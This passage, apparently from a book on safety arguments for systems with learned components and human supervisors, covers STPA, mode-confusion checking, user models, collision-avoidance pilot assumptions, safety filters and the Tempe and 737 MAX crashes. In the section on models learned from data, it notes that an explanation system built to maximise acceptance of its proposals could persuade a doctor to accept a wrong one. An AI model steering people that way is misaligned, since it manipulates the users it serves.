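People who prefer proofs object that STPA doesn't guarantee that its list of hazards is complete. Leveson and Thomas say that the four types of unsafe action are provably complete. Even if they are, an analyst can still overlook a context in which an action is unsafe, or a reason it might happen. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way to write the causal scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps in them. He also wants to help new practitioners who get stuck, which suggests that the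 ordinary method's results depend a good deal on the analyst.

STPA considers only the worst case, so, like a safety case without failure statistics, it gives no probability to compare with a numerical target. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more, with less time and money. This is encouraging, but it comes from the people who developed and teach the method, and finding more scenarios doesn't necessarily mean fewer accidents.

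I think the objection is right about what STPA can't do, but it leaves out where proofs get their specifications. A verifier checks only the properties that somebody gives it. The proofs about single ACAS Xu networks did not cover the encounters that end in collisions because nobody had written a property for them. STPA is a way of looking for properties worth proving. Leveson and Thomas point out that the control structure is not a model that a computer can run, partly because it often includes people, but that the resulting requirements can be precise enough to build one. For example, a computer can check the requirement that the driver can always tell from the display what the machine will do next.

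### Finding mode confusion by computer

Mode confusion is a mismatch between the state an automated system is in and the state its user believes it is in. In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002), Asaf Degani of NASA and Michael Heymann of the Technion in Israel showed how to search for it systematically. They describe both the machine and the user's mental model as sets of modes with rules for switching between them, then run the two descriptions side by side and look for points where they diverge.

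Suppose the train's system has three modes. In "brake" mode, it brakes automatically when the network detects a person. In "warn" mode, it only sounds a buzzer, because fog has made the images too poor to justify automatic braking. In "off" mode, it does nothing. The system switches between "brake" and "warn" by itself as the fog comes and goes. The cab has one lamp, which is green in the first two modes and dark in the third. According to the manual, a button turns the system on and off, and the train brakes for people when the lamp is green.

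A driver who learned the system from this manual has a mental model with two states, green and dark. Pairing these states with the system's three modes gives six combinations. The search starts with the system off and follows every possible event.

| Event | Machine's mode | Lamp | What the driver expects if the network detects a person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Off | Dark | Nothing | Nothing |
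| The driver presses the button | Brake | Green | The train brakes | The train brakes |
| Fog comes down | Warn | Green | The train brakes | The buzzer sounds |

The mismatch appears after two events. Write $d(m)$ for what the display shows in mode $m$, and $r(m, e)$ for the machine's response to an event $e$ in that mode. The search has found two modes, $m_1$ and $m_2$, with

$$d(m_1) = d(m_2) \quad \text{but} \quad r(m_1, e) \ne r(m_2, e)$$

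The two modes look the same to the driver but respond differently. In fog, the driver may hear the buzzer and wait for the train to brake.

A shared display is not always a fault. If the two green modes were a daytime and a night-time version of the detector, and the train braked in both, the driver wouldn't need to know which was running, and an extra lamp would just be one more thing to watch. The search therefore also shows which information the display can leave out.

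The designers could fix the problem with an amber lamp for "warn" mode. If the manual explains the lamp, a new search finds three reachable pairs and no mismatch. They could instead leave the lamp as it is and write in the manual that fog turns off automatic braking. The driver could then work out the mode by looking out of the window, but only if the system switches modes in the conditions the driver would call fog. If it switches in a light mist that the driver hardly notices, the mismatch returns.

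Six pairs are easy to check by hand, but a machine with 20 on/off settings has more than a million combinations. To check machines of that size, John Rushby, who later argued alongside Bloomfield for guarding untrusted components, used a model checker, a program that explores every reachable state of such a description. In *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises* (2002), he applied one to the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner. Pilots set an altitude and expect the autopilot to level off there. The model checker found that if they adjust the rate of climb at the wrong moment, they can cancel the levelling-off without realising it, and the aircraft climbs past the altitude.

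Human factors researchers already knew about that surprise, so Rushby's example shows that the method can find a real problem, but not how many unknown ones it would find. The results also depend on the mental model the analyst supplies. Rushby suggests taking it from training material or human factors experts, or using simple rules of consistency. A search that finds nothing shows only that a user whose thinking matches the model exactly won't be surprised. The analyst still needs evidence about users to establish whether real drivers think that way and what they do when the buzzer sounds.

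The search has another limit when a component is learned. The modes "brake", "warn" and "off" belong to the conventional software around the network, and engineers can list them. The network has no mode that indicates it is about to make an error, such as missing a worker in a grey coat, so engineers cannot wire a warning lamp to one. The search can show whether the driver will know that the system has detected fog, but not whether the driver will know that the network is wrong on a clear day.

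### Putting belief into a proof

The search for mode confusion treats the machine as a set of separate modes and leaves out physical motion, while the proofs about closed loops include motion but usually leave out what the controller believes. João Martins, André Platzer and João Leite (2019) combined physical motion and belief in *Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic for Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems* ("doxastic" means "about belief"). Their logic extends an earlier one by Platzer for proving that a machine stays safe however it moves under given equations. They added a way to state that a controller believes something, and an operation that changes the controller's beliefs after an observation without changing the world.

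Take an aircraft that can descend at up to 10 metres per second, with a controller that makes a new decision every 5 seconds. It can lose 50 metres between decisions, so it must be more than 50 metres up before it starts to descend. The altimeter may be wrong by up to 20 metres. Consider the rule

$$\text{descend only if } B(h > 50)$$

Here $h$ is the true altitude in metres, and $B(h > 50)$ means that the controller believes $h$ is above 50. In such a logic, the controller believes this if $h$ is above 50 in every situation it considers possible. With this altimeter, that requires a reading above 70. The true altitude is then above 50, and the aircraft is still in the air when the controller decides again.

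Suppose a designer forgot the difference between belief and truth and let the aircraft descend whenever the reading was above 50 metres. At a reading of 55, the true altitude could be 35, and the aircraft would reach the ground after 3.5 seconds. A proof that used the true altitude instead of the reading would not reveal this. People who verify closed loops can also add a sensor error to their equations, as in the example of the downhill train with an inaccurate speedometer. The logic has the advantage of modelling belief separately, so one can reason about what the controller has learned and when.

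Martins and colleagues showed that the rules of their logic are sound and used them to prove the safety of a simplified controller for an aeroplane. A model of the Überlingen collision would be much more complex, because it would have to include what the air traffic controller and two crews believed, and perhaps what each of them believed about the others. Beliefs in the logic also change only as the modeller specifies. A driver may forget a warning, misread a display or stop believing an alarm that has often been false, and the modeller would have to write rules for all of these.

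### Applying the analysis to AI assistants

Recent work on human-AI teams mostly follows STPA in using diagrams and lists of possible failures, with few proofs. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, describe a person and an AI system as two loops of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. Analysts find every point where information crosses from one loop to the other, and for each crossing they go through a list of questions about the AI. They ask, for example, whether a small change in input changes its output a lot, and how it reports its uncertainty. They also ask whether the person might rely on the output for something the designers never intended, or ignore it.

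The worked example is an invented assistant that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. Larwood and colleagues took the idea from an incident in December 2023, in which a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft earlier after it had declared a fuel emergency. They looked closely at the moment when the controller reads a recommendation and identified three ways it could go wrong:

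- The recommended sequence keeps changing.
- The controller can't make sense of it.
- The controller can understand it, but only after too much thought.

They then looked for causes and effects of the second failure. A possible cause is that the airport's situation is at the edge of what the developers designed the AI for. A possible effect is that controllers stop reading the recommendations, or accept them without understanding them. These call for different remedies, and Larwood and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in how often operators accept the AI's advice.

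None of the three failures requires the recommendation to be wrong, so a test of the assistant's accuracy could miss all of them. The airport is fictional, and no controllers took part. The example shows what failures an engineer can think of with this method before building anything, but not how often they would occur or whether a team without the method would have missed them.

To label the arrows for a real control room, analysts need to know what information its operators use. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, collected such details in a workshop with companies that run power grids, railways and air traffic control. Grid operators need the current state of the grid, forecasts of supply and demand, and the availability of each possible action, because they must wait before reusing some switches. The information that air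 traffic supervisors use to decide how to divide up the airspace is scattered across several platforms.

Mussi and colleagues also describe the last time to decide, after which a decision comes too late. It is the deadline minus the time that the action takes. If an overloaded power line will disconnect in 15 minutes and the remedy takes 10, the operator has to decide within 5. If the operator also needs 2 minutes to check an AI's recommendation, the recommendation must arrive within 3. If a correct recommendation arrives after 4 minutes, the operator must either accept it unchecked or miss the deadline.

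Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, map the information that passes between operators, an AI assistant and their surroundings. They want operators to have mental models of the infrastructure, the AI, their colleagues and their own strengths and weaknesses. They describe GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission grid. It presents evidence for and against several options instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject, which should make it harder for operators to agree without thinking. This design is meant to improve information flow, but a hazard analysis would still have to cover the effects of late or wrong evidence.

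All these methods rely on somebody telling the analysts how people actually work. Habli and colleagues noted, for example, that intensive care nurses sometimes depart from the written prescription procedure in an emergency. Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance* describes a study in which researchers proposed a system that would let a nurse record an unprescribed drug and alert a doctor at once. The nurses replied that nobody could design this into the system, because managers would try to stamp out the practice if they learned of it. A control structure drawn from the hospital's rules would have shown every drug following a prescription, and an analyst who checked it against those rules would have found nothing missing.

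## Modelling what users do

Even if a nurse or a driver gets the right information, a safety argument has to show what they will do with it. Suppose one version of the train's camera network detects 99% of people on the track but raises so many false alarms that drivers cancel one in ten correct brake commands. Another version detects only 95%, but drivers cancel just one correct command in a hundred. The train brakes for 89% of people with the first version ($0.99 \times 0.90$) and for 94% with the second, so anyone who tested only the networks would choose the worse version.

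Some researchers want formal safety arguments to include the user. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, argue that working out the consequences of an AI's outputs requires considering how people respond to them over time. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, write that safety analyses have traditionally treated the operator only as a safeguard against the machine's failures, although operators also fail.

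To include users in a proof or simulation, engineers need a user model, a description of what users perceive, believe and do, precise enough to compute with. Wang and Pinto consider a user model harder to build than a model of the machine, which engineers design themselves, or of its surroundings, for which they can draw on knowledge of the field.

### Four families of user model

| Family | What it expresses well | Main weakness |
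|---|---|---|
| Task models | The order of a user's actions, and departures from it | Seldom include probabilities or the reasons for errors |
| Cognitive architectures | Timing, memory and attention, and how errors arise from them | Laborious to build and brittle |
| Human reliability estimates | How often people get a task wrong | Depend on expert judgement, and describe sequences of events poorly |
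| Models learned from data | How particular people respond in particular situations | Uncertain for situations missing from the data |

A task model breaks a job into activities and single actions, with rules for when each may start, repeat and end. Human factors engineers already write such models to design procedures and training. A computer can search every sequence of actions the model allows, but an ordinary task model describes only correct behaviour, so the search leaves out users' errors.

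Cognitive architectures, such as ACT-R and SOAR, are programs that imitate human memory, attention and reasoning. Researchers have used them to reproduce how pilots take a wrong turn while taxiing. Analysts mostly run them as simulations, which can't cover every case, and Wang and Pinto find them unsuitable for systematic verification.

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to make errors. *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior* (Bolton, Zheng and Kang, 2021) explains that early methods such as THERP treat a person's mistake much like an equipment failure. In a later method, CREAM, experts judge whether each of nine conditions, such as the time available and the quality of the procedures, helps or hinders the person, and adjust a basic error probability accordingly. An assessor can compare the result with a numerical target. But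 different versions of CREAM have given inconsistent predictions for the same work, so other researchers revised it.

Models learned from data can capture differences between individuals. *Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations* (Chan, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) models how each explanation from an AI shifts a person's belief. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 30% chance that a patient needs surgery, then sees an explanation that seems three times as likely if surgery is right as if it is wrong. The doctor's belief rises to $0.9/(0.9 + 0.7)$, or 56%. The system infers the strength of each explanation from the person's final choices and shows the most persuasive ones first. Its stated objective is to make people adopt the AI's proposal as often as possible. Chan and colleagues expect explanations to expose nonsensical proposals, but an accurate user model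 could also help a system persuade a doctor to accept a wrong one.

No family of models covers everything a safety argument needs. Wang and Pinto list 12 kinds of model for formal verification. One represents probabilities, three represent beliefs, and none represents both. None of the simulation models they list represents beliefs. This is a serious gap for learned components, because a driver who supervises the camera network has to judge how likely the network is to be wrong in today's weather, and that judgement is a belief about a probability.

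Researchers have so far mainly used belief models to explain accidents after they happened. One team applied such a model to the Air France 447 crash of 2009 and reproduced the investigators' conclusion that the pilots had stopped believing their displays. Because the team already knew that conclusion, the result doesn't show that the model would have predicted it.

### Checking a procedure for slips

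Consider a small procedure that a computer can check completely. Before leaving the depot, the train driver wipes the camera lens. To avoid a false alarm, the driver switches detection off first and on again afterwards, using a single button that changes it from on to off or from off to on. The correct task has four steps:

1. Press the button, which turns detection off.
2. Wipe the lens.
3. Press the button, which turns detection on.
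4. Drive away.

The safety property is that the train never moves with detection off:

$$\square\, \neg(\text{moving} \land \text{detection off})$$

The square means "at every moment", and the rest means "not both moving and without detection".

A model checker describes the driver and machine together with a single state: the number of steps finished (0 to 4), whether detection is on, whether the train is moving, and whether the driver has already made an error. This gives $5 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 40$ possible states. A driver who follows the procedure passes through five of these states, and the property holds in all five.

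If the model allows the driver one error, either leaving out a step or doing it twice, the search reaches 13 states, and in one of them the train is moving with detection off. The model checker then prints a counterexample, the sequence of events that leads to that state. In one such sequence, the driver forgets to press the button before wiping the lens. Detection is still on, so the press in step 3 turns it off, and the driver drives off with detection off.

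| Driver's error | Detection at departure, single button | Detection at departure, separate "on" and "off" positions |
|---|---|---|
| None | On | On |
| Forgets step 1 | Off | On |
| Does step 1 twice | Off | On |
| Forgets step 3 | Off | Off |
| Does step 3 twice | Off | On |

Errors in steps 2 and 4 don't violate the property. A switch with separate positions fixes three of the four dangerous errors. The remaining one, forgetting to turn detection back on after finishing the main job, is what psychologists call a post-completion error. An interlock that keeps the brakes on while detection is off prevents it. The search then finds no violation, however many steps the driver leaves out or repeats. But a driver could still press the button after leaving the depot, so the interlock should also stop a moving train. The analyst would discover this only by including mistimed actions among the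 possible errors.

*Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2012) describes a way to automate this kind of analysis. Analysts who add errors by hand tend to include only the ones they expect. Here, the analyst writes the correct task and sets a maximum number of errors. The software adds omissions, repetitions, jumps to another part of the task and actions that don't belong there, then translates the result for a model checker. In a case study of a radiation therapy machine, one of the generated errors led to a potential problem, and the researchers found a design change that prevents it.

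The number of cases to check grows quickly as procedures get longer. With 20 steps and up to three omissions or repetitions, at most one per step, the driver can go through the procedure in 9,921 ways, before counting the machine's own states. Wang and Pinto identify this growth as a general limit on formal models of people and machines.

The search also doesn't show how likely a counterexample is. Suppose drivers forget step 3 once in 100 cleanings and make each of the other three dangerous errors once in 1,000. The switch with separate positions then fixes three of the four kinds of error but prevents only about 23% of the dangerous departures. Bolton, Zheng and Kang combine the error-generating method with probabilities from CREAM so that analysts can deal with the most likely problems first. They demonstrated this on a cash machine. For a train, engineers would still need evidence that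 the probabilities are right for its drivers.

### The pilot inside a collision-avoidance system

Collision avoidance already relies on a very simple user model. TCAS, the system on both aircraft in the Überlingen collision, chooses its instructions assuming that the pilot will respond in a standard way. According to the FAA's introductory booklet on TCAS II, the pilot should begin to manoeuvre within 5 seconds of the first instruction, at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, until the aircraft climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute. If TCAS later strengthens or reverses the instruction, the assumed delay is 2.5 seconds.

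Suppose the aircraft is flying level and receives a "climb" instruction $T$ seconds before it would meet another aircraft at the same altitude. If the pilot responds after $\tau$ seconds with acceleration $a$ and reaches a climb rate $r$, the aircraft gains a height of

$$h = r(T - \tau) - \frac{r^2}{2a}$$

The standard response has a climb rate of $r = 25$ feet per second and a vertical acceleration of $a = 8$ feet per second squared. With 25 seconds' warning and a 5-second delay, the aircraft climbs about 461 feet, which is enough if safety requires 400 feet. After a 10-second delay it gains only 336 feet, and if the pilot never responds it gains nothing. The longest acceptable delay is about 7.4 seconds. The strength of the pull matters less here, since a pilot who responds after 5 seconds but pulls half as hard still gains 422 feet.

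A model of the pilot needs more than a correct average delay. If a pilot has a one-in-six chance of starting the manoeuvre in each second, the average wait is 5 seconds, as the designers assumed, but about 23% of responses come after 8 seconds or more, which is too late in this encounter.

Doing the opposite of a TCAS instruction can be worse than ignoring it. If both aircraft have TCAS and both crews follow their instructions, one climbs, the other descends, and they end up 922 feet apart vertically. If the crew told to climb does nothing, the separation is 461 feet. If that crew descends instead, both aircraft lose the same height and the separation is zero. The 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen happened in a similar way.

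Any proof about such a system depends on an assumption about how the pilot responds. In their analysis of ACAS Xu, Bak and Tran assumed that the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and at once, so their proofs of safety do not cover a pilot who waits 8 seconds. Engineers can allow for slower pilots by making the system issue advisories earlier, but some of those advisories will come when the aircraft would have missed each other anyway. Pilots may then respond more slowly to the next advisory.

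### Treating the user as a player in a game

Bajcsy and Fisac propose a more general way to include assumptions about people in a safety argument. They describe the interaction as a game between an AI and a human, each of whom has an internal state and takes actions that change the world. The human's internal state includes beliefs and intentions. The AI can't observe that state, so it relies on its own internal state $z$, which represents all the information it has about the situation.

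The designers then specify a bound on human behaviour, the set of actions that the person might take given $z$. They also specify a failure set $F$ of states that must never occur. The safe set contains every starting state from which the AI can avoid failure whatever the person does within the bound:

$$\Omega^* = \{z_0 : \exists\, \pi^{AI}\ \ \forall\, \pi^{H}\ \ \forall\, t \ge 0,\ \ z_t \notin F\}$$

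Here $\pi^{AI}$ is a strategy for the AI, $\pi^{H}$ is any permitted strategy for the human, and $z_t$ is the state at time $t$. Computing the set means modelling the human as an opponent who tries to cause the failure.

The train gives a simple example. It travels at speed $v$ metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared after a one-second delay. The driver may cancel the automatic braking, but only for a total of three seconds. A cancellation costs the most distance if it comes at the start, when the train is fastest. So the train can always stop before reaching a person at distance $d$ if

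$$d \ge v + 3v + \frac{v^2}{2}$$

At 20 metres per second, this gives 280 metres. Different assumptions about the driver give very different results.

| Longest cancellation of a correct brake command | Distance needed at 20 metres per second |
|---|---|
| None | 220 m |
| 3 seconds | 280 m |
| 10 seconds | 420 m |
| No limit | No distance is enough |

With no limit on what a person might do, the safe set is empty whenever somebody is on the track. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu noticed the same difficulty with proofs that allow every possible input, since a pilot can always crash an aircraft. A worst-case guarantee must therefore assume some limit on the person's behaviour. Even a sensible limit may have significant drawbacks, because the network must now recognise people at 280 metres instead of 220, and the system will brake for more harmless objects.

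Designers could instead predict the driver's behaviour from data. If records show that drivers almost never cancel a correct command, the designers might choose 220 metres, which avoids much unnecessary braking. But if a driver does cancel the command for three seconds, the train reaches the person at about 11 metres per second. Bajcsy and Fisac want a compromise in which predictions adjust the bound to the situation but still include unlikely behaviour. They suggest that language models could generate the possible responses, because they have learned from a great deal of human behaviour. That might work for common reactions, but the guarantee would not cover any response that the model never generates.

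The safe set is the basis for a safety filter. Like the guards described earlier, the filter has a monitor and a fallback, but it also takes the person's next actions into account. It replaces any action proposed by the AI that would leave the fallback unable to prevent failure. For example, the formula permits at most 13.8 metres per second at 150 metres from a person, so the filter would block any command to go faster. Bajcsy and Fisac prove that if the system starts in a state from which the fallback works, it stays out of the failure set with any main AI and any human behaviour within the bound.

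The theorem applies only to failures as the AI's own state represents them, so the filter has the same weakness as other guards that rely on the network's perception. The proof also requires a monitor that correctly predicts whether the fallback will succeed, but Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that a learned monitor will probably give only statistical assurance.

They hope to extend such filters from vehicles to conversation. In their example, a chatbot helps a child make popcorn. If the chatbot recommends "a bowl", the child might put a metal one in the microwave, so the filter would change the advice to a microwave-safe bowl. They propose this as a research programme and have not tested the filter on people. The failure set and the bound on what a child might do are much harder to specify for a chatbot than for the train.

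### Deferring to a person with a bounded risk

A system can also leave some decisions entirely to a person. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents CARE, a method that limits the probability of a wrong final decision when an AI decides some cases and a person decides the rest. CARE handles yes-or-no questions, such as whether a workplace video shows a hazard.

The AI first gives an answer and a confidence. CARE corrects both, using earlier cases in which the AI and the person disagreed, and applies similar corrections to similar cases. If the corrected confidence is above a threshold, the AI's answer becomes the final decision. Otherwise the person decides, and CARE learns from the person's answer.

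The threshold comes from cases that people have already labelled. In simplified form, for a risk limit of 5%, CARE looks for a confidence level that wrong answers exceeded in at most 2.5% of past cases. The stricter figure makes up for using the same labels both to train the correction and to set the threshold. CARE also weights the past cases, because the ones it sent to people aren't a random sample. The resulting guarantee is

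$$P(\hat{Y}_t \ne Y_t) \le \epsilon$$

where $\hat{Y}_t$ is the final decision at time $t$, $Y_t$ is the correct answer and $\epsilon$ is the chosen limit. It holds at every step while the system learns, but only as an average over the kinds of case that may arrive. If 10% of cases occur in fog with a 30% error rate and the rest have a 2% error rate, the overall risk is 4.8%. This meets a 5% limit although the system is unreliable in fog.

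Zhang and colleagues tested CARE on four tasks. The table compares it with an older method that sets a threshold without correcting the AI, both with a 5% limit. The last column, calculated from their results, gives the error rate among the human decisions at which the total error rate would be 5%, if nothing else changed.

| Task | Cases sent to a person, older method | Cases sent to a person, CARE | Wrong final decisions, CARE | Human error rate that uses up the margin |
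|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting collisions in driving | 50.3% | 26.6% | 4.36% | 2.4% |
| Detecting hate speech (one of eight detectors) | 54.0% | 21.5% | 3.71% | 6.0% |
| Detecting workplace hazards in videos | 57.1% | 21.7% | 3.79% | 5.6% |
| Deciding whether a robot should carry out an instruction | 90.5% | 50.8% | 4.76% | 0.5% |

CARE greatly reduces the number of human decisions. It improved with experience in the driving tests, sending 43.8% of the first 1,000 cases to the "human" but only 25.6% of the last 1,000. The average risk stayed below 5% on most tests but reached 5.31% with one hate speech detector. The experiments used approximations that the theorem doesn't cover.

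The last column matters because the guarantee assumes that the person is always right. The tests used the benchmark's reference labels instead of a human reviewer, and in the driving task these labels came from a more detailed simulation. In the robot task, a human reviewer who made more than about one mistake in 200 would push the total error above the limit. The reviewer also receives the cases that are hard for the AI, and many of them may be hard for people too. Any wrong answers from the reviewer would also enter the data CARE uses to learn and to set its thresholds.

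Engineers could measure reviewers' errors and include them in the limit. If the limit is 5%, and reviewers decide 20% of cases and get 10% of those wrong, their errors account for two percentage points, which leaves three for the AI. This works only if the reviewers' error rate stays the same after the system enters service.

### When people adapt to the system

The most serious objection to user models is that people change their behaviour in response to the system. Wang and Pinto cite research in which operators missed more automation failures when the automation was more reliable. In other experiments on process control, temporary errors reduced operators' trust even when the errors had no lasting consequences. A model fitted before a system enters service may therefore not describe how people behave once they are using it.

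Suppose the train's network misses one person in 100, and drivers notice and brake for 90% of those. Both then miss one person in 1,000. The developers improve the network so that it misses only one in 1,000, and they predict a combined rate of one in 10,000. If drivers who rarely see an error now catch only 40% of them, the actual rate is six in 10,000, which is lower than before but six times the prediction. If drivers stopped checking altogether, the rate would be one in 1,000, the same as before the improvement.

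CARE might have a similar effect. As it learns, it sends fewer cases to the reviewer, who gets less practice on easy ones. Its guarantee also assumes that cases are independent and come from the same distribution. If drivers start taking more risks because they trust a collision warning, the distribution of cases changes.

One reply is that designers can set a bound on what people do without predicting why they do it. If a driver becomes impatient and cancels braking more often, but never for more than three seconds, the 280-metre guarantee still holds. The safest way to obtain such a bound is to build it into the machine, for example by making the brakes come back on after three seconds, so that designers don't have to rely on a psychological claim about drivers. This works for buttons and levers but not for attention, because no mechanism can ensure that a driver looks up and recognises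 a track worker whom the network has missed.

Designers can also monitor behaviour in service. If a driver cancels 10% of correct brake commands instead of the assumed 1%, the chance of seeing at least one cancellation in 20 such commands is 88%. Large changes can therefore show up quickly if there are 20 correct commands to observe, but a driver may go years without a real emergency. Staged alarms would supply more data, though drivers who suspect a test may respond differently.

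The model could also be updated as people change. CARE already recalibrates its threshold after changes to the AI, but its theorem doesn't cover changes in the reviewer's accuracy. An update based on observed behaviour comes after the behaviour has changed, and may change it again. For example, people may learn to ignore warnings if the system starts giving more of them.

Bajcsy and Fisac's formalism can in principle include a user's adaptation, because it lets the human's internal state change with each interaction. A fixed error rate can't represent adaptation, which is a reason to model the user and the machine together. But nobody knows the equation for how a driver's trust changes over months, and Wang and Pinto found only a few computational models of trust. Until better models exist, a designer can get the strongest guarantees by limiting what the user's actions can do to the machine,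 and must rely on observation wherever safety depends on the user noticing something.

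## Whether a safe component makes a safe system once people use it

A safety argument that relies on people to notice a component's errors needs evidence about those people. It is unclear how useful the evidence about the component remains when they use it.

The case for the component starts with the point that a supervisor who can only correct errors can't add any. If a network errs once in 1,000 cases, the system errs at most once in 1,000, even if the supervisor is asleep. When the network alone meets the target, the argument doesn't depend on how attentive supervisors are, and any errors they catch make the system safer still. If supervisors turn out to cause problems, designers can automate fully, so the question of how people affect the system's safety no longer seems to arise.

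The opposing case is that people who can correct a component's errors may also ignore its correct alarms, follow its wrong advice, and check it less as it improves. Saberi (2022), in *The Human Factor in AI Safety*, describes a mining engineer who thinks most evacuation alerts are false. He ignores a correct one, and miners are injured. A more accurate alert system would have helped only if he had come to believe its alerts.

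Saberi also argues that the choice between two components can depend on the user and the task. For an employee who trusts software blindly, the safer email filter misses fewer scams, even if it blocks more genuine messages. For a mother who trusts a film recommender blindly, the safer recommender wrongly approves fewer films for her daughter, even if it leaves out many suitable ones. These are toy examples without data, but in either case, choosing by accuracy alone could lead to the wrong product.

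### The arithmetic of human checking

Let $e$ be the share of cases in which the component errs, and $c$ the share of those errors that people catch. The share of cases that still end in an error is

$$H = e\,(1 - c)$$

The figures in this table are invented.

| Component's errors per 10,000 cases | Share that people catch | Errors left per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1 |
| 5 | 75% | 1.25 |
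| 5 | No supervisor | 5 |
| 1 | No supervisor | 1 |

Halving the component's errors makes this system slightly worse if the share of errors that people catch falls from 90% to 75%. People then miss 25% of the errors instead of 10%, so more errors get through even though the component makes half as many. The better component helps only if people still catch more than 80%.

The catch rate can fall even if nobody becomes careless. Suppose five of the original ten errors are obvious and people catch them all, while the other five are subtle and people catch four, which gives the 90% in the first row. If the developers then fix the five obvious errors, people catch four of the remaining five, or 80%. The component now makes half as many errors, but the system's error rate is unchanged because one error in 10,000 cases still gets through.

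People can also replace a correct output with a wrong one. If they do this in a share $w$ of the cases that the component gets right, the formula becomes

$$H = e\,(1 - c) + (1 - e)\,w$$

With the figures in the first row, a $w$ of one in 10,000 doubles the remaining errors. Even if the component is perfect ($e = 0$), errors occur at the rate $w$. The bound that favours component evidence therefore holds only if people can't override correct outputs, or almost never do.

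### The death in Tempe

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was in the driver's seat and was supposed to take over in an emergency. In its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera that faced the operator.

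| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | "Bicycle", outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's path; plans to steer round her | Looking down |
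| 1.2 | "Bicycle", fully in the car's path; holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Takes the steering wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. Its designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

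Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car gave no signal when it began. If braking within the system's limit could no longer prevent a crash, the car wouldn't brake hard just to reduce the impact. By simple arithmetic, braking at that limit of 7 metres per second squared from 1.2 seconds before impact, without the delay, would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid interference between radars.

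These choices are defensible only if the operator is watching the road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. But the operator was streaming a video on her phone, and had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving.

Uber could have checked its assumption with the cameras it had pointing at every operator, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings. When the company did review some, between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators who had broken its phone rule. About five months before the crash, Uber also reduced the crew from two people to one, who then had to record unusual events as well as watch the road.

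The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin, a lawyer, objects that the operator became a "liability sponge". Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, while Uber settled with the victim's family. Htin thinks that anyone who passively watches a mostly reliable system will disengage and look for stimulation. Streaming a video for a whole trip is more deliberate than a lapse of attention, and the NTSB treats it that way, but the difference matters little for a safety argument because both make the operator less likely to catch the system's errors.

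People who trust better components can also cite this case, because Uber later reran the scene in simulation with newer software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. But Uber was testing the car because it expected errors, so its argument for using public roads depended on the operator, and it had hardly any evidence about operators.

Ordinary driver assistance has the same weakness. The NTSB found inattention and overreliance on automation among the causes of crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. Both cars could steer and respond to slower traffic but needed constant supervision. After Williston, the agency recommended that six manufacturers develop better ways to sense whether drivers are engaged and to alert them when they aren't. After Tempe, Uber went back to two operators and installed a camera system that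 sounds a chime when the one in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. Such a camera may not detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, the function that caused the Boeing 737 MAX's two crashes, was conventional software with no learned component. It pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings met the air at too steep an angle. False sensor readings activated it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, and all 346 people on board the two flights died.

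Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", which in the FAA's scheme allows it to be 10,000 times as probable as a catastrophic failure. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that this classification depended on Boeing's expectation that pilots would easily recognise that the stabiliser (the part of the tail that MCAS moved) was moving, counter the movement at once with the normal controls, and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Boeing assumed that crews could deal with a malfunction correctly within three seconds, although the crews didn't know the system existed.

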